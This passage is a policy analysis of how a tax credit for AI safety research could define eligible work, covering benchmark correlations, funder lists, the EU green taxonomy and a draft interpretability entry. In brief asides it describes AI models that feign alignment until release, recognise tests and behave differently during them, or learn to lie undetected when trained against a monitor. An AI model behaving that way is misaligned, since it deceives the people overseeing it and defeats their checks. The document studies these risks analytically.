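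Congress could limit the loss of certainty by keeping section 41(d) for work on products and using the OECD criteria only for basic research. Examiners would then apply the familiar test to the debugging tool, and the new one only to the $8 million project and perhaps the replication. The basic research would still need a stated connection with safety. The OECD defines basic research as having no particular application in view, but its narrower category of oriented basic research would supply that connection because it starts from a recognised or expected problem. The developer would have to name the problem at the start, since a discovery about how models represent information could also help its engineers build a more capable model.

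## Separating safety from capabilities by purpose, activity or effect

Capabilities research can pass both research tests, so a safety credit needs a separate rule for what counts as safety. A purpose rule depends on why the company did the work. An activity rule depends on whether the work is on a list of qualifying activities. An effect rule depends on whether the work improved safety more than a general gain in capability would have.

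### Purpose rules

A purpose rule has to state how strong the safety motive must be. If safety must be the sole purpose, any commercial motive disqualifies the work. If it must be the dominant purpose, the company may have other motives as long as safety is the strongest. If it only has to be a substantial purpose, safety must be an important motive, but the project can have other important ones.

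The choice of purpose test matters most for the example developer's $30 million mixed training project. At a 25% rate, ignoring the base year, the developer would receive no credit under a sole-purpose rule and $7.5 million under a substantial-purpose rule. Under a dominant-purpose rule, the whole $7.5 million would depend on which motive an inspector finds stronger, unless the law lets the company split the cost.

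Australia's research tax incentive uses both stricter versions. The dominant-purpose test applies to supporting research, meaning work that makes an experiment possible, if that work also produces goods or services or is of a type that the law excludes from core research. A company can claim such work only if supporting the experiment was its main reason for doing it. The government's *R&D Tax Incentive Guide to Interpretation* (2020) defines a dominant purpose as the "prevailing or most influential" one. To identify it, the company weighs all its reasons for the work and considers when the need arose, how the experiment depended on the work, and whether it would have done it anyway. Making a part for a test rig is likely to pass if the part has no other use. A patent search can pass if the company mainly wanted to design its experiments, but not if it was looking for a gap in the market.

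The guide accepts written records, oral statements and expert opinions as evidence. An AI developer could file the proposal that secured the project's budget, the minutes of the meeting that approved the project, and the product plans from the same period. The product plans may be the most revealing, because a project already in them would probably have gone ahead without any concern for safety. According to the government's *Check if you are eligible for the R&D Tax Incentive*, companies must assess each activity separately, even within a single project. A developer could therefore claim for a safety experiment inside a larger training programme.

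The test will lose its main use if Australia stops subsidising supporting research in 2028 as planned. The government released draft legislation in September 2026, according to *What the 2026 Budget Means for Your R&D Tax Claims* (2026) by the Australian advisory firm Fullstack.

Australia's sole-purpose test is newer and closer to what a safety credit needs, because it separates research that reduces an industry's harm from research that improves its products. Parliament has excluded gambling and tobacco research from the incentive for income years from July 2025, except for work aimed solely at stopping or minimising harm, as Swanson Reed's *Law now passed to exclude tobacco and gambling activities from eligibility* (2026) explains. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 56, 2025-26* (2026), the change followed a 2024 newspaper report that gambling companies were claiming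 the incentive, including A$43 million by the betting company Tabcorp.

Swanson Reed's *Exposure draft released for exclusion of gambling and tobacco companies* (2025) reproduces the Treasury's worked example, in which a company develops software that forecasts sports results and helps set betting odds. The company's experiments appear to meet the ordinary definition of research, but it cannot claim because it has not shown that its only purpose was to learn how to minimise harm.

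The accounting firm RSM argues that the sole-purpose test may be impossible to meet, since most research on reducing the harm of tobacco is part of wider product development. It adds that a company can use the same model of customer behaviour for harm reduction or marketing. Grant Thornton's *Proposed R&D Tax Incentive changes* treats the strictness as a deliberate way to keep out mixed-purpose projects. In AI, a sole-purpose test would admit a study of deception in small models that the developer will never sell. It would probably exclude a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, because the developer also wants the filter to make its service easier to sell.

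Companies can game any rule based on purpose because they write the records of their own motives. In *Gaming & Tobacco R&D Tax Incentive Updates*, Fullstack advises start-ups to "reframe for harm minimisation" and asks whether they can "spin" their innovation towards preventing addiction. An inspector could give more weight to documents that predate the credit, but within a few years staff would write every project proposal with the credit in mind.

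### Activity rules

Under an activity rule, a company can claim the credit for work on a list written by the legislature, whatever its motives. The company files a description of the work, test logs and staff records, and an inspector compares them with the list. This is easier than checking a motive. However, the company can stretch an entry to cover ordinary product work, and the rule excludes any method that researchers invent after the legislature has written the list.

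Entries named after whole research fields are the easiest to interpret too broadly. "Robustness" could cover both a defence against deliberate attacks and a general improvement in how well a model handles awkward sentences. Research on AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, suggests this ambiguity is common.

### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether higher scores on safety benchmarks reflected anything beyond higher capability. Their title is a name for presenting capabilities progress as safety progress. They tested 27 base models, which have had only general training, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to answer users. The method has three steps:

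1. Give each model a capabilities score. The researchers combined results from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using the weighted combination that accounted for the most variation among models. For the chat models it accounted for 70.8%.
2. Score the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher number always means safer.
3. Compare the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the models come in the same order on both, zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

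The study covered roughly two dozen safety measures, including a few for image models. The chat models' results varied widely:

| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
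| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

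The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

The name of a field was a poor guide to a test's correlation. Within robustness, the jailbreak tests had negative correlations, while an older test built from deliberately difficult language questions had one of 81.5%. Two versions of a single bias benchmark had correlations of −37.3% and 76.8%. The choice of formula could also matter. One common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another had 20.1%. A list of specific methods would therefore be safer than a list of fields.

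The main argument for an effect rule is that when scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capabilities, ordinary progress will probably improve them anyway, which weakens the case for subsidising the work. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

### Measuring an effect

An effect rule would count only the safety gain beyond what the capability gain predicts. Suppose a developer's model improves its score for resisting attacks from 60 to 72 while its capabilities score rises by 5 points. If other models have gained 2 safety points for each capability point, the expected safety gain is 10 points and the project gets credit for the other 2. The developer would file both sets of scores and the data used to calculate the expected gain.

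*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes something similar for a public fund, which would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a threshold. But Ren's correlation describes a benchmark across dozens of models, and a project usually changes only one, which is not enough to calculate a correlation.

The relationship between safety and capability also seems to change over time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) extends the exercise from the chat models of 2024 to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The correlation between capability and performance on misalignment tests was −0.45 among its original 21 models and 0.07 among 19 newer ones. For all 40 it was −0.16, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original result. A figure calculated from last year's models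 could therefore give the wrong expected gain for this year's. In the same study, 11 of the 22 models with jailbreak scores refused every harmful request. A developer whose model already has a perfect score cannot show any improvement, however good its new research.

Developers could also game the rule through their choice of benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those with the same capability label rank models in similar ways, while those with the same safety label often do not. The paper does not attribute this to poor design, since a safety concept may have several dimensions. Even so, a developer could run several safety benchmarks and file the most flattering result.

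A developer could also make the model refuse more often. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and finds three separate abilities, one of which is strictness in refusing requests. Three benchmarks of harmful requests sit at one end of that scale, and one that penalises refusing harmless requests sits at the other. An effect rule would need both kinds of test, and the developer would have to name them before starting work.

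Such a rule would still have something to measure, because safety is more than a by-product of capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores 24 models on 37 behaviours and finds that one general factor accounts for 60.2% of the variation in their scores. Among the 19 models with a published capabilities rating, that rating accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) removes the part of its alignment scores related to capability and finds that a common factor still accounts for 28.8% of the remaining variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. However, a reliable general score takes many tests and many models.

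Testing the same model with and without a safeguard is more practical for a single claim. Ren and colleagues report that researchers have often abandoned the convention of holding the model constant, but a tax law could require it. A developer can test a filter cheaply by switching it off, but testing a change to training is expensive because it may require a second training run.

Existing research credits cover failed experiments, but no version of an effect-based rule handles them well because they have no effect to report. The rule also excludes research that produces knowledge without changing a model.

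### What relabelling is worth

Arbel argues that a modest credit would not make an elaborate scheme worthwhile. This holds for a project the developer does not otherwise want. A 25% credit on a new $30 million capabilities project leaves the company paying $22.5 million, so it would not start the project for the credit alone.

By contrast, the example developer could gain $7.5 million by relabelling the $30 million project already in its budget, at the cost of some paperwork. Suppose that if an inspector rejects the claim, the company must repay the credit plus a 20% penalty, or $1.5 million. Ignoring the paperwork, the company would profit on average from relabelling unless the chance of rejection was above 83%.

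The credit could even increase capabilities research. A project that costs $30 million and is worth $25 million to the company would normally not go ahead. If the company can pass it off as safety research, the cost falls to $22.5 million and the project becomes profitable.

Concern for its reputation might deter a company from outright fraud, but much relabelling would not look like fraud. Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept research as safety work simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. The engineers on a mixed project may sincerely believe they are doing safety work. Arbel concedes that companies can in principle game tax credits, and he recommends public prizes and rankings partly because he thinks prestige is harder to fake.

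### Four cases

Four kinds of work show where the rules disagree. The activity rule in this comparison uses broad entries such as "alignment" and "robustness".

| Work | Dominant-purpose rule | Activity rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Probably fails | Passes as alignment | Mostly fails |
| Interpretability | Depends on why the project began | Passes if listed | Fails if it changes no model |
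| More reliable agents | Probably fails | Passes as robustness | Passes only for a reduction in harmful actions |
| Removing cyberattack material from training data | Passes | Passes if listed | Passes against an unfiltered version |

To train a model on human preferences, a developer has people compare pairs of answers and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers often call this alignment, but people generally prefer answers from more capable models. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 62.1% between capability and rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. They concluded that developers can raise such scores without making their models safer. Most of this training makes a better product, and that is usually its main purpose. The part that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests has a better claim to the credit, and the developer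 could prove its effect with jailbreak tests.

The example developer's $8 million study of how models represent information would be hard to classify under a purpose rule. The Pigouvian mechanism paper treats interpretability as serving both safety and capabilities, so the claim would depend on records showing which safety problem the team set out to solve. An effect rule would reject the study outright. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their analysis because it had no well-established benchmarks, and a discovery about representations may not change any model for years.

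Customers will pay for agents that finish more of their tasks, so a developer would make agents more reliable even without a credit. Some of the same work may stop an agent from deleting files by mistake or ignoring an instruction to stop. Of the three rules, an effect rule best distinguishes these results, because the developer can measure completed tasks and harmful actions separately. *Safety, or Just Capability?* supports treating them separately, since it finds that models from different organisations with similar capability scores can differ in safety.

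The last case is a safeguard that deliberately removes a capability. Suppose the example developer takes cyberattack material out of a new model's training data to limit misuse. The model scores 80% on a test of hacking skill, while a version trained on the unfiltered data scores 90%. This is the fair comparison, and it shows that the safeguard worked. If the developer's previous model scored 40%, comparing the two releases would suggest that safety had become much worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the general problem that a stronger model may rate as less safe simply because it can do harmful things that a weaker one cannot.

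This work could pass all three rules and still earn only a small credit. If finding and removing the material costs $400,000, a 25% credit is worth $100,000, while the $30 million mixed project would earn 75 times as much if it qualified. The safeguard's larger cost is the sales lost because the model is less capable. For example, security firms that test their own systems for weaknesses may switch to a competitor's model. Lost sales are not expenditure, so even a 100% credit would pay only $400,000.

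*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) calls this kind of trade-off a "safety tax", and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to general capabilities. A credit on spending can reduce the cost of adding a safeguard, but not the damage it does to capabilities. The government would need a different instrument, such as a payment for results, to reward a safeguard that costs little but makes a product less attractive.

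### Combining the rules

Requiring a project to pass all three rules would exclude the interpretability study, while requiring only one would admit ordinary preference training, because a broad list of activities would include it. A better combination would start with a list of specific methods and add a dominant-purpose test to exclude listed work that the company did mainly to improve its product. The company would not have to prove that listed work had an effect, so failed experiments and basic research could still qualify.

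An effect test could then give methods not on the list a second way to qualify. The developer would name its tests in advance, compare the same model with and without the method, and report any change in general capability. This would let new methods qualify before the legislature updates the list, but only if they succeed.

Under this combination, refusal training could qualify as a listed method, but general preference training could not. The interpretability study would qualify if its original proposal named a safety problem. Agent research would qualify through the second route if it reduced harmful actions, and removing dangerous training data would qualify through either route.

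Relabelling the $30 million project would also become harder, because the company would have to match the work to a specific method and explain why the project was, or was not, in its product plans. A determined company could still prepare those records with the credit in mind. The drafter could limit the amount wrongly claimed by testing each activity separately, as Australia does, so that one safety experiment could not qualify the entire training project.

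## Writing the list of eligible safety activities

A legislature that wants to list specific safety methods can draw on existing lists. Funders publish the topics they will pay for, and researchers who count safety papers have to decide which ones to include. Although these lists were made for other purposes, they show which methods specialists agree on and which ones a drafter will have to decide about.

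### What funders pay for

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, published one of the more detailed lists. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas, sorted into five groups:

- exercises in which one team tries to make a model misbehave and another tries to prevent it
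- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims until they release it
- transparency, which includes interpretability
- theoretical methods of predicting how a model will behave, including how often it will fail in rare ways
- other approaches, including work to clarify what the risks are

Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), attaches conditions to many of the areas, and one of them directly addresses the overlap between safety and capabilities. Applicants who wanted to search for misbehaviour had to look for "competent" violations, in which a model effectively pursues a goal that its developers tried to rule out. Misunderstandings and mistakes did not count, because Open Philanthropy expected those to become rarer as developers made models more capable. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that there is no bright line between the two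 kinds of failure, but a tax drafter could still write each entry around failures that are not expected to go away as models improve.

The UK government's AI Security Institute chose much broader wording for its Alignment Project. The institute's *Our priority research areas* covers any project that addresses one of two challenges: stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to (control), or designing systems that do not try to (alignment). It suggests topics for each academic discipline but welcomes projects on other topics. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists dozens of questions about misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), testing and oversight, but likewise allows proposals outside that list if they serve the same scientific aim.

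Funders can use open wording because specialists read every proposal before any money is awarded, and a fixed budget limits the total. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in its first round. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it awarded over £27 million to just over 60 projects. A tax credit has no such selection, so every company that meets the definition gets the money, and usually claims it after finishing the work. The topics on a funder's list are therefore more useful to a drafter than its wording.

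A topic's absence from one of these lists is also weak evidence that it is not safety research. UK AISI deliberately favoured areas that it thought the field underrated, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged a bias towards areas its staff knew well.

### What experts agree on

The broadest attempt to agree on research priorities began at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which merged earlier agendas from companies, academics and governments. It divided technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, added a fourth area, societal resilience,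 after a year in which misuse and malfunctions grew. This area covers preparing society for failures that developers do not prevent, for example by patching vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The two editions are meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, a review, backed by 29 governments, of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less suitable for deriving tax categories because it reviews risks and safeguards rather than ranking research topics. The Singapore agenda draws on the report and links its chapters to the report's, so a drafter who starts from the agenda gets much of the same material in a more convenient form.

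Some of the agenda's priorities need something other than research. On child sexual abuse images, Casper and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and see slow standardisation and adoption as the problem. They also think developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods. A company that installs a well-known filter is not doing research under either the US or the OECD test, so a list of research activities would do little to encourage this kind of safety work, however it is worded.

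### What researchers count

Researchers who measure the size of the field have a problem closer to a tax authority's, because they need a rule that works on thousands of papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found no accepted definition, so it wrote its own. It counts research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. A paper must be mainly about this, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. General improvements in accuracy or efficiency do not normally count, even though they can make a system more robust.

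Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a narrower definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They counted only technical work on developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers papers at the three main machine-learning conferences up to 2026.

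| Study | Papers examined | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles on AI | Staff labelled a sample, and software applied their definition to the rest | About 2% of AI research was about safety in the first estimate |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, January 2022 to July 2024 | Researchers chose the best of 11 categories for each paper, then checked their choices with a language model | 80 safety papers |
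| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 conference papers, 2019 to 2026 | A language model read each title and abstract | 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% |

The percentages are not comparable because one study covers AI research in general and another covers only three selective conferences, but the breakdowns by topic are more informative. Among the company papers, 39% were about improving human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. At the conferences, interpretability was the largest category with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

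The choice of definition also changes which companies count as safety researchers. ETO's *AI safety* ranks companies by the number of safety articles published between 2019 and 2024. The German engineering company Robert Bosch is in the top ten with 93 articles, ahead of Nvidia, while OpenAI and Anthropic are absent. ETO's definition covers any AI system, including the software in a car. In the conference study, which counts research on the most advanced models, OpenAI has 74 papers and Anthropic 51. A tax credit that used ETO's definition would probably give a good deal of money to companies its sponsors did not have in mind.

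None of these accounts reports how often two people, or two programs, put the same paper in the same category. ETO gives the nearest figure, but it applies to the simple rules used to build the training data, not to the finished classifier. ETO kept only rules, such as the presence of certain keywords, for which at least 74% of the flagged articles were really about safety. Delaney and colleagues changed some of their choices after the language model's check, but do not say how many. Their first version also missed some relevant papers because of a coding error.

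The Treasury could measure how consistently inspectors apply a list before it takes effect. Suppose two inspectors separately classify the same 200 project descriptions, each accepts 30% of them, and they give the same answer on 80%. Two inspectors who each accepted 30% at random would agree on 58%, because both would accept 9% and both would reject 49%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here it is (80 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or about 0.52, so the inspectors are only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A list with this result would need clearer entries.

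### The eight proposed areas

The table compares the eight areas in the memo by Americans for Responsible Innovation with five of these lists. It splits the memo's security area in two because the other lists treat its halves differently.

| Area in the memo | Open Philanthropy | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | ETO | Delaney and colleagues | Conference study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
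| Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security against attacks on a model's behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Governance | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Human-AI collaboration | Oversight only | Oversight only | Yes | Oversight only | Oversight only |
| Bias and fairness | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
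| Security against unauthorised access | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data privacy | No | No | Mostly no | No | No |

There is near-consensus on the first four rows, but their boundaries vary. The conference study counts interpretability as safety but puts explainability (usually, giving users reasons for a system's decisions) in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability. ETO counts explainability as safety.

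Whether governance work should be eligible depends on what the term covers. The Singapore agenda excludes policy research but includes how a company organises its own risk management. Coefficient Giving funds governance under another programme, its *Request for Proposals*, whose last round closed in January 2026. The definition matters less for a tax credit because most governance research is social science, which section 41 already excludes.

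Some lists include only the part of human-AI collaboration that helps people supervise AI systems. That would be a better entry than the memo's broad one. Privacy and protection against unauthorised access have little support as categories of safety research, although both may deserve public money for other reasons. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model clearly reduces risk, and a legislature could list it separately.

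The lists differ most on bias research, and the memo's sponsor has described it in two ways. The memo covers methods for "identifying and mitigating discriminatory outcomes", while Haykel's explainer covers methods for ensuring that all users get comparable benefits. Under the explainer's wording, a developer could claim the credit for making its chatbot as fluent in Portuguese as in English, which would also win it customers in Brazil. The example developer's $5 million of research on bias and social effects would earn up to $1.25 million in credit under a list like ETO's, and probably nothing under one like Open Philanthropy's.

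The memo also has no entries for evaluations, removing dangerous knowledge from models, or work on risks that arise when several AI systems interact, though most of the other lists include these activities. A company might fit some of this work under "risk management practices" or "robustness", but its claim would then depend on the inspector accepting that interpretation.

### Popular work and neglected work

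A list based on what researchers publish most would miss some of the work that specialists value. Control research is half of the UK institute's remit, and Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund tests of control methods. Yet Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control in the period they studied, and only 9 of the 2,328 papers in the conference study were about it. Publication counts also omit work that companies keep private for commercial or security reasons.

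The most popular category has the opposite problem. Improving human feedback accounts for 31 of the 80 company papers, and much of that work makes models more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues looked at why companies might do each kind of research, considering reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting product. They found three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

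- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misbehaved in order to study them
- the safety of interactions between AI systems
- safety by design, such as formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways

Their data end in July 2024, and companies' priorities may well have changed since. A legislature could still use their method to give neglected areas priority, or even a higher rate, and to list human-feedback research only where it addresses a specific danger. The 2026 Singapore agenda similarly warns about research on overseeing systems that humans cannot reliably check. Casper and colleagues note that such methods are not uniquely valuable for safety, because developers could also use them to build systems that humans cannot monitor.

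### How the EU taxonomy works

Even when drafters agree on the topics, they still have to word each entry tightly enough. The European Union had the same problem defining "green" investment. Its 2020 Taxonomy Regulation sets out when a company or fund may describe an economic activity as environmentally sustainable. The regulation lists six objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water, moving to a circular economy, preventing pollution and protecting biodiversity.

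A cement maker that wants to call its production sustainable goes through these steps:

1. It checks that cement manufacture is on the list. If so, the activity is "eligible", which says nothing yet about how clean it is.
2. It shows a substantial contribution to one objective. For climate, its emissions must be below 0.469 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of cement.
3. It shows that the plant does no significant harm to the other five objectives, for example by polluting a river.
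4. It meets minimum safeguards on human rights and business conduct, which come from OECD and United Nations guidelines.

An activity that passes every step is "aligned", and large companies report what share of their turnover and investment is aligned. The distinction between eligible and aligned would also be useful in a safety credit, because it would make clear that a listed project must still pass the remaining tests.

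Parliament and the member states left the numbers out of the regulation and had the European Commission set them in "delegated acts", a form of secondary legislation. The Commission consults experts before it adopts one, and either Parliament or the member states' Council can then block it. The first act on climate takes up 349 pages of the EU's Official Journal.

Two further categories cover activities that are not green in themselves. An enabling activity, such as making parts for wind turbines, helps other activities contribute to environmental goals. It must not lock the economy into equipment that undermines those goals in the long term. A transitional activity has no feasible low-carbon alternative yet, so it can qualify if it is among the best performers in its industry and does not hold back cleaner options.

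### Gas, nuclear power and simplification

The transitional category produced the taxonomy's most serious dispute. In 2022 the Commission added natural gas and nuclear power, subject to conditions. The ordinary limit for electricity from gas is 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over the plant's life cycle. The new act let plants with construction permits issued by the end of 2030 emit up to 270 grams per kilowatt-hour, counting only direct emissions, provided, among other things, that they replaced dirtier plants and switched to low-carbon gas by the end of 2035. The Commission's expert advisers had criticised the draft. In the European Parliament, 278 members voted to block the act, fewer than the 353 needed, and 328 voted against blocking it. Austria sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025.

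A list of safety activities would invite similar pressure, and money would depend directly on what it included. Training on human feedback is the most likely counterpart to gas. Developers could argue, with some truth, that it is the best available method for making models behave and that a list without it would leave out the largest part of their published safety work. If the legislature creates a transitional category, it should write each entry's expiry date into the statute.

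The other complaint about the taxonomy was the paperwork. In July 2025 the Commission adopted simpler rules, which apply from January 2026. Companies no longer have to assess activities that together make up less than 10% of their turnover, investment or operating costs. The Commission estimated that the reporting templates would have 64% fewer data points for ordinary companies and 89% fewer for financial ones. It also simplified some tests of significant harm, particularly those on chemicals. In December 2025 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to limit the wider sustainability reporting rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover.

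The exemption for minor activities would not work well in a tax credit. A company loses little by leaving a small activity out of its environmental report, but it would lose money by leaving one out of a tax credit claim. If the IRS instead paid small claims without assessment, companies would have a reason to split large projects into small ones. A better lesson is to keep each entry short and ask only for evidence that a research team would have anyway.

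### A draft entry for interpretability

Interpretability fits the taxonomy's idea of an enabling activity. Learning how a model stores information makes no model safer, but it may help other researchers detect deception or remove dangerous knowledge. An entry in the same form might read:

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Activity | Research that examines the internal workings of a trained AI model in order to explain, predict or change its behaviour, or that develops methods for doing so. Routine use of an existing method does not qualify. |
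| Contribution | Before starting, the company names the problem it is addressing from a published list, such as deception, sabotage or hidden dangerous capabilities. If the project develops a practical method, the company compares it with the best available method that does not use the model's internal workings. If the project is basic research, the company states what it expects to learn about the problem. |
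| Harm excluded | The company does not claim for applying the results to improve a model's general performance. It does not train a model for release to satisfy a safety monitor that came out of the research. |
| Evidence | A dated plan, records of the experiments (including failures), the results of any comparison, and a note of how the company has used the findings in training. |

The comparison comes from Open Philanthropy, which required it from applicants who wanted to put interpretability to practical use. The requirement was reasonable because, in one study the funder cites, adjusting a model's internal values reduced bias no better than rewriting the model's instructions. In another, a method that ignored the internals better estimated how often a model would produce a rare output. Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear how much unique practical value interpretability offers.

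The draft entry requires a team to compare its method with the alternative, but the method does not have to perform better. If only methods that beat the alternative qualified, the credit would exclude much honest research, and a team could not know when it started whether its costs would count. Open Philanthropy did not require the same comparison in every area of interpretability. Applicants studying how models represent concepts instead had to explain which limitation of the leading technique they were addressing. The draft's separate condition for basic research follows that example.

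The two exclusions address different harms. Open Philanthropy notes that good interpretability research might identify parts of a model that are "noise", and that removing them could improve performance. Removing them is capabilities research, even if the same team does it. The ban on training against a monitor excludes work that could make models less safe. Suppose researchers build a detector that reads a model's internal values and signals when the model is lying. If the developer then rewards the model for not setting off the detector, the model may learn to lie without being detected. The Singapore agenda warns that using monitors as a training signal can make them less reliable. The draft applies this ban only to models intended for release, so that researchers can still study the effect in the laboratory.

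A company could break the second exclusion after receiving the credit. The law would need to let the IRS recover the money if that happened within the normal period for reopening a tax return, usually three years.

### The $12 million interpretability line under the draft

The example developer's $8 million study of how models represent information would qualify if the developer named a listed problem in its plan. A plan to test whether different models represent deception in similar ways, so that one detector could work on all of them, would meet this condition, but a plan to test only whether they represent similar ideas in similar ways would not. The law would also need to accept basic research, as the OECD criteria do.

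The $3 million debugging tool helps engineers fix wrong answers. The list of problems does not include wrong answers in general, and fixing them mainly improves the product. The tool would therefore fail the contribution test unless the company had designed it for a listed problem. The $1 million replication would qualify if the original result concerned a listed problem and the team had a specific technical reason to doubt that result.

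At a 25% rate, ignoring the base year, the developer would receive $2 million for the study, or $2.25 million with the replication. If the entry were only "interpretability", the developer could have received $3 million for the whole line. The difference is modest because most of this spending was aimed at knowledge. A detailed entry would matter more for a field such as robustness, where ordinary product work is easier to include.

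### Where the comparison with emissions fails

Safety has no unit of measurement equivalent to emissions per tonne, which two inspectors visiting the same cement plant should calculate nearly identically. Casper and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in testing usually gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, since testers may have missed something worse. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

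Emissions tests have had the same weakness. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution during them. But researchers could drive the cars on ordinary roads and measure their emissions. Nobody yet has an equivalent test that reliably reveals when a model misbehaves only in rare situations. The draft entry therefore requires a plan and a comparison where the taxonomy would set a number. These requirements are easier to check than a safety gain, but a company can meet them with mediocre research.

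Even for climate research, the taxonomy covers only "close to market" work on technologies already shown to be able to cut emissions in realistic conditions. This means at least level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. An equivalent rule for safety would exclude the $8 million study and most other basic research.

The harm test is also harder to copy because AI safety has no agreed set of objectives, whereas the EU wrote six into law before it asked whether an activity harmed any of them. If the memo's eight areas all became objectives under a strict harm test, a project could qualify under one and be disqualified by another. For example, the Singapore agenda recommends monitoring chatbots in use to identify people who may be vulnerable. Better monitoring could prevent a suicide, but it would also involve reading very private conversations, and data privacy is one of the eight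 areas. It would be simpler to write the excluded harms into each entry, as the draft does.

Finally, a company that wrongly describes an activity as aligned with the EU taxonomy may mislead investors and damage its reputation, but it receives no money from the EU. A safety credit would pay 25 cents for every dollar of spending that qualified, so tax advisers would put more effort into exploiting each vague phrase.

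### Keeping the list current

Safety research changes faster than tax law usually does. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Adversarial robustness was the largest category until interpretability overtook it in 2023, and research on deception and monitoring grew from almost nothing. The Singapore agenda needed a new main heading after one year. When Open Philanthropy published its 21 areas, it said its priorities would probably change.

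The EU reviews transitional activities at least once every three years, which would be slow by this standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that having the credit expire after ten years would prompt a review of its effectiveness. That could work for the credit as a whole but not for the list, because a list written in 2019 and kept until 2029 would have missed most of the methods that researchers now use on language models.

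The memo would let the Treasury consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions. That is a sensible starting point, but Congress should also expressly authorise the Treasury to write the list, and to add and remove entries within limits that Congress sets. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes. If the law said only "AI safety research", a court could therefore substitute its own reading for the Treasury's list.

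The European Parliament can block a delegated act on its own. Congress could not give one of its chambers the same power over the list, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot overturn an executive decision by itself. Cancelling an entry would take a new law, which the president could veto. Congress should therefore put its firmest choices in the statute: the purpose of the credit, the four-part form of each entry, and any activity that the Treasury may never list.

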